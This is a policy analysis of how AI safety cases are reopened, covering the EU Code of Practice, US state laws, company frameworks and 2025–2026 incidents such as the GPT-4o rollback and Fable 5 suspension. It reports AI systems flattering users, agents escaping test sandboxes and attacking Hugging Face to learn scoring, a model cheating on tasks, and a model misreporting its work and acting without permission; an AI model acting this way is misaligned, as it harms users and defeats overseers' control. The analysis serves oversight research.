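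Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted that chapter, the safety part of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Under Measure 7.2, a Model Report has to give a detailed justification for considering the risks acceptable and list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. In the earlier example, the company whose model solved 12% of a set of hacking tasks could have written that its argument would fail if anyone got the model to solve more than 20%. When a researcher's new prompting method raised the score to 31%, the company could not easily have claimed that the result was irrelevant.

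This is the closest any AI rule comes to the limit in the ferry's living safety case, but it lacks two of that limit's useful features. The provider does not have to say what it will do when a condition comes true, and outsiders may not know the conditions. The AI Office sees the whole report, but the provider has to publish only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The researcher who got 31% might therefore not know that her result had invalidated the argument.

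Measure 7.6 requires an update when the provider has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its justification. The Code gives five examples:

- One of the conditions that the provider listed in advance has come true.
- The model's abilities or tendencies have changed materially, for instance because of further training or new tools.
- People are using the model, or building it into other products, in materially different ways.
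- A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
- New developments cast serious doubt on the earlier tests, or testing methods have improved materially.

The last example is unusual because, unlike the American aviation rule on reporting failures, it covers undercutting defeaters, such as the discovery that a test was faulty.

The deadlines are looser for new evidence than for changes a company makes itself. If a company deliberately changes a model in a way that calls for an update, it has to reassess the risks and finish the new report before it releases the change. If the evidence comes from elsewhere, the company has "a reasonable amount of time". It then has five business days to give the AI Office the new report, so if reassessing the model and approving the update takes eight weeks, the office could receive the report nine weeks after the finding.

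The public might learn of new evidence first. Providers must give some independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, and they normally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. This makes it harder for providers to avoid reopening an accepted safety argument by keeping the evidence private.

Providers also have to send the AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months, with three exceptions:

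- The model's abilities, tendencies and tools have not changed since the last report.
- The provider will release a more capable model within a month.
- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an older one for every systemic risk that the provider has identified.

The first exception does not account for the situation in which a scheduled review is most useful, when new evidence appears about an unchanged system. The Fukushima plant did not change between 2002 and 2008, but the estimate of the tsunami it might face did. ONR's ten-yearly review would look for that kind of change even if nobody had altered the plant. If new research undermines the case for an unchanged AI model, the provider still has to update its report, but only once it recognises that the research matters.

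### Relying on an older model's assessment

The third exception is part of a wider arrangement that lets a new model rely on the assessment of an old one. Suppose a company has assessed a large model, A, and then builds a smaller, cheaper version, B. Repeating every test on B would use up experts' time and probably find nothing new. The Code therefore lets the company treat A as a "safe reference model" and B as "similarly safe or safer" for a given risk, if B meets three requirements:

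- The company foresees no materially different way for B to cause harm.
- B scores no higher than A on relevant quick tests, within a negligible margin of error.
- No known difference between the models, such as a weaker safeguard, would materially increase the risk.

For that risk, the company can then skip outside testing of B before release, and it does not have to offer evaluators free access afterwards. It can skip the six-monthly updates only if B qualifies for every systemic risk the company has identified. A model can serve as a reference if it has been through the full assessment or if it was already on the market when the Code appeared on 10 July 2025. For those older models, which never had to pass the Code's assessment, the company must still have no reasonable grounds to think that their risks are unacceptable. This is a much weaker requirement than showing that the risks are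 acceptable.

American aviation law has a similar arrangement, under which the FAA approved the 737 MAX as a changed version of a 1967 design. The Code is stricter in one respect, because the new model must be no more dangerous than the old one. It also seems to prevent long chains in which model B relies on model A, C relies on B, and small increases in risk add up. A newer model can be a reference only if it completed the full assessment, so B doesn't qualify because it skipped parts of it.

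But when someone finds a serious fault in A, it may lose its status as a reference. The company then has six months to find another suitable reference for B or complete the assessment it skipped. B often has the same fault, particularly if the company built it from A or gave both the same safeguards. Six months is a long time to keep B on the market after its safety argument has lost its main support.

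Other parts of the Code may require faster action. A serious incident involving a similar model is one of the grounds for updating B's report, and the Code counts a reference model as similar. If the company concludes that B's risks are unacceptable, it cannot wait six months to deal with them. The Code is weakest when a fault in A has not yet caused an incident, because the company can then say that it is using its allotted time to check B.

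### Updating the report without withdrawing the model

When new evidence triggers an update, the provider has to repeat the full risk assessment, although it can reuse the parts that still apply. This reopens the safety case but does not require interim measures. The provider can keep the model on sale during the reassessment because its earlier finding that the risks were acceptable stands until it makes a new one.

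Under Measure 4.2, a provider that finds the risks unacceptable, or expects they soon will be, must act to make them acceptable before it proceeds. This can include restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model "as necessary". A provider that adds a better filter and reassesses the model can satisfy the Code without withdrawing the model. This is often sensible, just as the ferry company could keep sailing with 52 passengers. However, the provider itself decides whether the risks are unacceptable, chooses the measures and judges whether they worked.

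The AI Office receives Model Reports but does not have to approve them, so acceptance is the company's own decision. Under the Code, the executive who monitors risk should not also run research or product development, which partly compensates for this. That separation may help with the bias that Staw found in people who had made the original decision, but the executive who monitors risk still works for a company that earns money from the model.

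Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has also been able to act against providers. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists requests for information, access to models and recalls among the Commission's enforcement powers from that date. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act. The office has had these powers for only a few months and does not appear to have publicly ordered any provider to restrict or recall a model. Its power to demand information could matter sooner, because it lets the office investigate a doubt without first proving that a model is dangerous. The American nuclear regulator can demand answers from operators in much the same way.

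### State laws and company frameworks

American states mostly require companies to publish their own rules and follow them. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* traces California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act to the safety frameworks companies had already written voluntarily. SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

The table compares these laws with the EU Code and three company frameworks. Anthropic's entry comes from its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. The entries for OpenAI and Google DeepMind describe OpenAI's framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's of September 2025. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared both with the Code.

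| Rule | What triggers a review | Who decides | What happens to a released model | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Grounds to think the justification is undermined; every six months for top models, with exceptions | The provider | Restriction, withdrawal or recall "as necessary" if risks are unacceptable | AI Office; the public may get a summary |
| California, SB 53 | Yearly review of the framework; a new or substantially modified model | The company | No general duty to withdraw it | The public; a state emergency office, within 15 days of discovering a critical incident |
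| New York, RAISE Act | Much as in California | The company | No general duty to withdraw it | The public; a state office, within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | A Risk Report every three to six months; a significantly more capable model | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | They decide case by case | Board, trustees, staff; the public gets a redacted version |
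| OpenAI, April 2025 | A new frontier model; a change that makes earlier reports no longer apply | Company leaders, advised by a safety group; a board committee can overrule them | Leaders decide case by case | The board committee; the public, at launch |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Regular tests for dangerous abilities; new findings after release | An internal governance body | The company may revise the safety case and safeguards | Government authorities, as an aim, if a model poses a serious unmitigated risk |

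The company decides in every row. None of the rules imposes an automatic restriction when a review begins, unlike the ferry's entry, which imposes one when the heel passes its limit.

The state deadlines are short but apply only to incidents. California's definition covers events such as a death caused by loss of control over a model or an injury resulting from its theft. It would not normally cover a researcher's finding that a company's tests had underestimated a model, for the same reason that aviation's 24-hour rule does not cover a faulty test.

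Anthropic's policy has a similar gap. Anthropic promises a separate analysis between Risk Reports when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, or starts using such a model internally in a way that poses significantly greater risks, but not when new evidence undermines the argument for a model already on sale. Each Risk Report covers the position up to 30 days before publication, and the next may come six months later, so evidence that just misses one report could take about seven months to appear in the next. Anthropic may well act sooner, but the policy does not require it to explain itself sooner.

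Some parts of Anthropic's policy help with reopening. Each Risk Report must describe safeguards that have changed since the last one. If Anthropic started using a new model internally between reports, it must reassess in the next report whether that decision still looks reasonable given what it has learned since. Few safety regimes require a company to reconsider its past decisions so directly. The rule would be better if it also covered public releases.

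People other than its writers also read the argument. Anthropic has to share the unredacted report with at least 200 employees, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is separate from management, can demand an outside review. An outside review is required only if the report covers a model above a certain level of ability and the company has removed information that a safety researcher would need. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. They are free to publish their disagreements, but they only advise the company's leaders, who make the decision.

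In September 2026 OpenAI proposed safety cases for frontier training as well. The EU Code already covers a model's development, but most of the review points in the table come at or after release. By then customers rely on the model, so withdrawing it harms them as well as the company. A safety case for training would set out the argument earlier, when a pause would lose the company time and computing power but would not affect users. British nuclear developers already build their safety cases in stages like this. The same problem would remain, though, if the company that wanted to continue the training run also decided whether its case still held.

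### Changing the standard

A company whose safety argument has failed can repair the argument or lower the standard the argument has to meet. For the ferry, passing a new trial with 5,520 kg of sandbags would repair the argument for carrying 60 passengers. If the ferry failed the trial, the harbour authority could still allow 60 passengers by tolerating some water over the sill, but the passengers would be less safe. In both cases, the records would show an amended case with the same limit.

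Under AI rules, the safety argument goes in a Model Report or Risk Report, and the standard it has to meet goes in the company's framework. The EU Code requires a company to reassess its framework at least once a year, record how and why the framework changes, and give the AI Office the new version within five business days. SB 53 requires a company to publish any material change to its framework, with the reasons, within 30 days. Neither requires outside approval of the change, whereas on British nuclear sites ONR has to approve any change to an approved operating rule.

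This matters particularly in California, where the law requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. A company that loosens its framework and publishes its reasons also loosens its legal duty. The rule therefore encourages companies to promise only what they are sure they will do.

Many changes to a standard are justified, because companies wrote their first frameworks before anyone had much experience of the dangers, but the timing can invite suspicion. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard for models that might help people make biological weapons, so that it no longer had to protect them against theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. Anthropic's reason was that the main danger came from large numbers of people getting round a model's safeguards, and that few employees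 were capable of stealing the model. That may be right, but a company that could not meet its own standard in time would have had a reason to make the same change.

Anthropic has also revised its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Under the July 2026 version, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI roughly doubles the pace of progress. The July revision clarified that Anthropic would not count a doubling that other factors cancelled out. For example, if progress would have fallen to half its normal pace without AI, and AI tools brought it back to normal, that doubling would not cross the threshold. Anthropic reasons that the threshold should detect the start of runaway acceleration, and that a steady pace suggests the trend will continue.

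This is a sensible reading of the threshold's purpose, but the same threshold also helps decide when an outside review is required and when Anthropic's remaining commitments to delay a model apply. Outsiders therefore need to know which results depend on the new wording. The August Risk Report helps by listing the changes to the policy since the previous report. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the original text of safety goals that the company has completed or meaningfully modified, so readers can check what it first promised.

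Whenever a company changes its standard and its argument together, it could also state whether the model would have passed the old standard. If the model would have passed, the change made no difference to the decision to go ahead. Otherwise, the company would have to defend the new standard as its reason for going ahead. This would take little extra work, because the company would normally have the test results already.

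### Why Anthropic dropped its pause pledge

The largest change of this kind came on 24 February 2026, when Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy replaced the company's unconditional promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic's first policy, published in September 2023, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still included the promise.

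Anthropic now separates what it will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It attributes the change to a collective action problem. If a careful company pauses while others continue, the least careful set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive said it made no sense to make promises alone if competitors were "blazing ahead".

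Anthropic still commits to delaying models above the research-automation threshold in two situations. While it has clear evidence of a significant lead over its competitors, it will delay such a model until it can strongly argue that the catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. In other situations, it says it would "strongly consider" pausing. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that other companies' models are just as dangerous, its board and its trust must both approve.

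OpenAI's April 2025 framework similarly lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The company must confirm that the risks have changed and publicly announce the adjustment.

Critics replied that the promise had been valuable because it was firm. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter recalled that Anthropic employees had presented the earlier policy as an explicit commitment that he should hold the company to, in contrast to vaguer statements about not pushing AI capabilities forward. Someone also noted that Holden Karnofsky, who defended the change, had once written a report supporting "if-then" commitments, in which a company agrees beforehand what it will do if a danger appears.

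Anthropic's argument is partly reasonable. A pause by one company might do little good if its rivals carried on, and a company that no longer intends to keep a promise should say so before the promise falls due. The new policy also requires regular Risk Reports and more outside scrutiny. But competition in AI was not new in 2026. Anthropic could have foreseen when it wrote the policy in 2023 that rivals might not pause, and a promise to pause is most useful when it is hard to keep.

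The critics are right about the effect on reopening. Under the old policy, a finding that the safeguards were inadequate had a set consequence, as the ferry's 8-degree limit does. Under the new one, the same finding usually leads to a judgement by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who must weigh it against what competitors are doing. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since argued for legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wrote that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". The state laws in the table require a company to report that something went wrong, but let it decide whether to hold the model back.

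## Whether frequent AI updates make reopening easier or harder

An aircraft design can stay in service for half a century, but an AI company may replace a model within weeks. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after it launched in ChatGPT in May 2024. Each update changes the system that the company's safety argument describes, so somebody has to decide again whether the argument holds. Frequent updates could make mistakes easier to correct by prompting more reviews, or harder to correct by leaving too little time for each one.

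### Why updates could make reopening easier

The people who approve a new version do not have to admit that they were wrong about the old one. If a safety engineer doubts a safeguard, the company can strengthen it in the next release and call the change an improvement. Britain's nuclear reviews also remove some of the blame, but they happen every ten years, while AI developers can do this several times a year.

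Companies can also undo a release quickly, because most leading developers run their models on computers they own or rent, and customers reach them over the internet. In 2025 OpenAI needed about 24 hours to return GPT-4o users to an earlier version. In 2026 Anthropic cut off every customer from two models within five hours of receiving a government order. Customers who get the previous version back still have a working product, so a rollback disrupts them much less than a withdrawal. If the FAA could have replaced every 737 MAX with an older 737 overnight, it would have had far less reason to wait for more data.

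Repairing an AI model takes little construction. A seawall at Fukushima would have taken years to build, whereas Anthropic trained a new safeguard for its Fable 5 model in under three weeks. The data centres are expensive, but the company can use them for another model during a repair.

Evidence also builds up fast. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each of them had one conversation a week, a fault that appeared once in a million conversations would appear 500 times in the first week. The ferry, which makes about 500 crossings a year, would take 2,000 years to make a million. But heavy use helps only if somebody recognises the fault.

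### Why updates could make reopening harder

A new assessment usually reuses tests and assumptions from the last one, along with any errors in them. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a test cannot detect a certain danger, and that ten successive versions of a model all have that danger. If each version were given a different test, each with an independent 10% chance of this flaw, the chance that all ten tests missed the danger would be one in ten billion. If all ten versions were given the same test, the chance would still be 10%, even though the records would show ten passes.

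Anthropic warned in its October 2026 IPO prospectus that it increasingly uses its own models to build new ones, so flaws could pass from one model to the next and be "difficult to detect or remediate", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The company also said that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate them and add safeguards.

Frequent updates can make evidence out of date before anyone weighs it. Suppose outside researchers take four months to show that a safeguard is faulty, and the company releases a new model every two months. By the time they publish, the company has replaced the model twice and can truthfully say the finding concerns an old version. The researchers have to start again. It would be fairer to assume the fault persists until the company shows it is gone, since the company can rerun the researchers' test on its new model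 in an afternoon.

Withdrawing a new model is also expensive. Models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the last quarter before its prospectus, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. A company therefore stands to lose the most revenue by reopening a safety case in the first months after a release, when reopening would protect the most people. Customers can easily switch to a competitor, because no company has led the market for long and prices are falling. In September 2026 Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20%, two months after OpenAI cut its prices to a fifth of their previous level.

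Anthropic has also promised to pay for computing power whether or not its sales cover the cost. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put these agreements at around $450 billion over seven to ten years, most of which Anthropic cannot cancel. On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the company will let outside evaluators work inside it whatever its rivals do, but will slow development only if the whole industry does.

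### Published weights

The arguments about quick rollback all assume that the company controls the model. Some developers instead publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can download and run a copy. The developer can later warn users, publish a safer version or decide not to publish the next model, but it can't add a filter to copies on other people's computers or make anybody switch versions. Merck could stop selling rofecoxib even after more than four years, but a developer that has published a model's weights has no way to impose an interim measure or withdraw acceptance.

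Open models are too widely used for this to be a minor exception. Yeni Şafak reports that they processed more than half of the text traffic on Vercel, a platform for software developers, in August 2026, up from 13% in April, and that they trail the best closed models by only about four months. Vercel could stop offering a faulty model, but copies elsewhere would keep running. A developer that wants to publish weights therefore needs the safety case to be right when it is first accepted. It can improve its chances by first running the model for several months as a hosted service, which it can still withdraw.

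### Five reopenings, by date

OpenAI and Anthropic have both reopened decisions about hosted models or about how they train and test them. The table lists five examples, with their dates and who forced each reopening.

| | GPT-4o update (2025) | Fable 5 (2026) | OpenAI's summer pause (2026) | Anthropic's summer pause (2026) | OpenAI's autumn pause (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence arose | Before the release on 24–25 April | 9–11 June | 11–13 July | From April | 20 September |
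| Company noticed | 27 April | About 11 June | 20 July | By 30 July | By 25 September |
| Action taken | New instructions on 27 April, rollback from 28 April | Suspension on 12 June | Two-week training pause, with the largest run held back longer | Pause of several weeks in some training and testing | One run stopped, then a wider pause by 25 September |
| Public told | The same week, with a full account on 2 May | 12 June | 16 July of the attack, 18 August of the pause | 30 July of the incidents, 31 August of the pause | By 25 September |
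| Activity resumed | Earlier version back by about 29 April | 1 July | 28 August for the largest run | After several weeks | OpenAI set no date |
| Who forced it | OpenAI itself, after feedback from users | The US Commerce Department | OpenAI itself, after the victim reported an attack | Anthropic itself | OpenAI itself |

### GPT-4o and the testers' doubts

The April 2025 update made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI acknowledged that this could be dangerous for people with mental health problems.

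OpenAI's standard tests of the update looked good, and people in a small user trial seemed to like the new version. But some of the expert testers who had spent time talking to the model felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. It had to choose between the favourable results and the testers' impressions, and it released the update, a decision it described a week later as "the wrong call".

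The user trial was the kind of check that Rae and Alexander criticise, because it could hardly have revealed the model's sycophancy. Most people like flattering answers, so a sycophantic model would probably do as well in such a trial as a good one. OpenAI had also started rewarding the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, and it used the same sort of ratings to judge the result, so the trial was unlikely to detect a fault that came from training on users' approval.

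Reopening the decision was much easier than getting it right. OpenAI finished the release on a Friday and watched the early results, including user feedback, over the weekend. By Sunday it was convinced something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began the full rollback. The prompt change, an interim measure, came before the investigation, as it should in an emergency.

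Still, OpenAI went back to a version that it had also released without a sycophancy test, relying on its impression that the older behaviour was more balanced. It had not announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle, so users who noticed it had no official explanation. Small updates can easily escape scrutiny in this way, and a company that makes many of them may not know which one caused a problem. OpenAI thought several changes had caused the problem together, although each had looked harmless on its own.

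OpenAI then changed its rules for accepting a model. It promised to add sycophancy tests and to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was its testers' judgement. It also said it would announce minor updates. These changes matter more than the rollback because they apply to later releases.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both were built on the same model, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted organisations but released Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look dangerous. Within days, researchers at Amazon found a way past some of those safeguards.

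Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, told the company about the finding. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else, and they referred him to the Treasury secretary. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials. On 12 June officials spent hours unsuccessfully urging Anthropic to withdraw the model. That afternoon the Commerce Department used its export powers to bar foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, from both models. Anthropic cut off access for everyone because it could not reliably check anyone's nationality.

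Anthropic complied with the directive, but argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the flaw was narrow and should not lead to the recall of a product with hundreds of millions of users. It added that the same standard would halt nearly all new releases across the industry. It had warned at launch that no safeguard was perfect and that people would find ways around some of them. Its main claim was that nobody could use Fable 5 to obtain the dangerous abilities of Mythos 5.

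The evidence published since then mostly supports the company. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models could do everything that Fable 5 did in Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who was shown the report by Anthropic, told Axios that the government's response seemed out of proportion. Neither source is fully independent, because Anthropic ran the comparison and chose whom to show the report. But others can easily repeat the comparison, and Amazon and the government both had the material.

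Evidence that a company has predicted should change people's minds very little. Suppose officials had thought before the release that there was a 10% chance that Fable 5's safeguards were seriously inadequate, and that outsiders would find a narrow way past them within days 99% of the time if they were inadequate and 90% of the time if they were broadly sound. Finding one would then raise the chance from 10% to about 11%. If 11% was too high for the public release to continue, so was 10%, and officials could have objected earlier because Anthropic had told them several times about the planned release.

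The finding may not have been the government's only reason for the order. The order also covered Mythos 5, although Amazon's researchers had tested the safeguards on Fable 5. The Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency had been pushing for export controls before Fable 5 came out, and that officials had lost trust in Anthropic after it added about 50 organisations to the list of Mythos users that officials had approved. On this account, Amazon's report prompted officials to act on worries they already had.

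A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been "overly confident", and that officials would not have acted if the company had fixed the flaw or paused access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated. The source was on the other side of the dispute, but the criticism is partly fair. Anthropic could have proposed a limited interim measure on 12 June, such as sending every request about software security to its older Opus 4.8 model while it worked on the flaw. It is unclear whether officials would have accepted this. The measure they chose was far too broad for the flaw, because people lost access to the model for writing and research as well as for hacking.

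The suspension lasted 19 days. Anthropic added a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless programming requests. The company also reported that government testers found both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong", which suggests that the original safety argument was stronger than the order implied. In return for lifting the controls, the government got a say in later releases. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, the commerce secretary wrote that Anthropic had agreed to collaborate on future releases and to report malicious activity.

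The effects reached another company on 26 June, when OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. Officials had earlier recalled a model after its release, but this time they asked for restrictions beforehand.

### Agreeing beforehand how serious a flaw is

The dispute over Fable 5 was partly about how much evidence should be enough to withdraw a model, and neither side had a written standard. Anthropic has since been drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each new way past a model's safeguards on four questions:

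- How much can an attacker do with it that existing tools don't already allow?
- For how many different kinds of attack does it work?
- How much skill and effort does it take to turn it into a real attack?
- How easily can someone find out about it?

If this standard had existed in June, Amazon's finding would have scored very low on the first question, and the two sides would at least have been arguing about the same thing. The standard would also give developers the kind of predictability that nuclear companies want from the backfit rule.

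But frequent updates worsen a weakness in the first question, which compares the model with tools that are already available. Those tools improve with every release, so a flaw that would have counted as a large gain for attackers in June might count as a small one in December, only because several rivals had released models that could do the same. Models with published weights can raise this baseline permanently, because nobody can recall downloaded copies. One of the models that matched Fable 5 in Anthropic's comparison was Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot, a Chinese company known for its open models.

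The proposal is also vague about what follows from a score. Anthropic commits to immediate protective measures only for the most severe class, and its example is a flaw that attackers are already using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks. That trigger comes after harm has begun, like counting collisions to judge whether a car can see pedestrians. The commitment also applies only after someone confirms the severity, and the aviation rule on reporting failures has the same loophole.

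### The pauses after the incidents of July 2026

In July 2026 the evidence concerned how companies test and train models, and no public release depended on it. Between 11 and 13 July, during a test of hacking skills, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Such a test is acceptable only if the agents can't reach real targets, so the break-in contradicted the main claim OpenAI relied on.

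Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seem mainly to have wanted to learn how the test was scored.

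METR had already caught one of OpenAI's new models, GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way, the Center for AI Safety reported in early July. This doesn't show that the same model attacked Hugging Face, but it suggests that anyone reviewing the safety of OpenAI's tests in early July had reason to ask what an agent might do for a better score.

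OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on models it was preparing to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and it planned an independent review with METR, according to a summary published alongside the Anthropic statement on Fable 5. The tests had not been set up properly, and some dated back to April. Anthropic later said its measures included stopping outside hacking tests and pausing the riskier kinds of training for several weeks. Nobody appears to have forced the company to do this, though the attention OpenAI was getting may have encouraged it to look.

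One of the models involved was Opus 4.7. Anthropic was selling a newer version, Opus 4.8, by June and could have dismissed the incidents as outdated, but it treated them as evidence about its tests, which it was still using on newer models. This is the right way to handle old evidence, because a company may keep using a faulty test long after it has retired the model that exposed the fault.

On 20 September, about three weeks after OpenAI ended its first pause and restarted the large run, an agent in training got through a gap in its internet restrictions and put questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, promising to resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. The second escape does not prove that the August review was careless, since the September gap may have been of a different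 kind, but reviewing one escape gives only weak assurance against another.

The promise at least put the burden of proof back on OpenAI, as a shutdown order does with a British nuclear operator. Unlike the operator, though, OpenAI also decides when it has met that burden. Because a training pause takes nothing away from customers, the July and September incidents are also weak evidence about whether either company would voluntarily withdraw a popular model.

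### Why GPT-6.1 Astra does not belong in the table

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. In a Wall Street Journal interview that thezvi quotes, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, gave two reasons. The new model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

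Nobody had yet decided to rely on the model, so this was a refusal to accept a safety argument. No customer lost anything, and OpenAI plans to do more training on the same base model. The company said the model was not among those affected by its September pause, although the two decisions came within days of each other.

OpenAI's decision to cancel a version supports the idea that frequent releases make it easier to be cautious. GPT-6 Astra had been out for less than a month, so OpenAI could skip a version and still have a recent model to sell. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the cancellation as normal business. A manufacturer that releases one new aircraft a decade would find the same decision much harder.

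OpenAI's 2026 decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra fits the promises it made after releasing a GPT-4o update in 2025 despite its testers' misgivings. But the 2026 doubts came with test results, while the 2025 testers had only a feeling that something was off. OpenAI has not yet had to show in public that it would cancel a release because of such a feeling. Rejecting a new model also leaves the old one unexamined. OpenAI compared GPT-6.1 Astra with GPT-6 Astra, so a fault that both models shared would not have counted against the newer one.

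### Which motives have evidence behind them

Legal risk is the only motive with direct evidence in any of these cases, and in that case it encouraged reopening. According to Herrera and Nolan, the commerce secretary's letter about Fable 5 warned of criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic withdrew the model the same evening, having refused earlier that day. At Fukushima, by contrast, fear of lawsuits gave people reasons to keep the safety argument closed.

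During the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and its most recent funding round had valued it at $965 billion. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, suggests that this gave the company a reason to make peace with the government, since open hostility could have interfered with the sale. The same facts could explain why it resisted withdrawing its best product. No published document shows that the share sale affected either decision, and Anthropic's stated reason, that the flaw was minor, has held up fairly well.

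OpenAI explained the GPT-4o release by saying that users had responded well. This is evidence of misreading rather than greed or sunk cost, but it is the company's own account after the event, and a company would find it easier to admit that it had misjudged a test than that it had wanted to ship the product. Neither sunk cost nor reputation appears in the record as a reason for delay in the summer pauses. OpenAI announced a pause on 18 August, 29 days after its discovery on 20 July. Worry about reputation could explain that gap, but so could the time the company needed to find out what had happened.

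Anthropic's prospectus is the strongest documentary evidence of commercial pressure in general. Yeni Şafak reports that the company warned its safety measures could slow its progress relative to less careful rivals. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it also listed Dario Amodei's reputation among the risks to the business. But companies about to sell shares routinely list every risk they can think of, so these warnings show only that Anthropic knows about the pressure. Commercial pressure can also favor safety. The company warned that failing to manage the dangers of AI would harm its brand, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

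Most of what is known about motives at TEPCO and Boeing comes from emails, meeting notes and testimony made public by trials and a congressional investigation. No comparable records of how managers at OpenAI and Anthropic discussed these decisions have been published.
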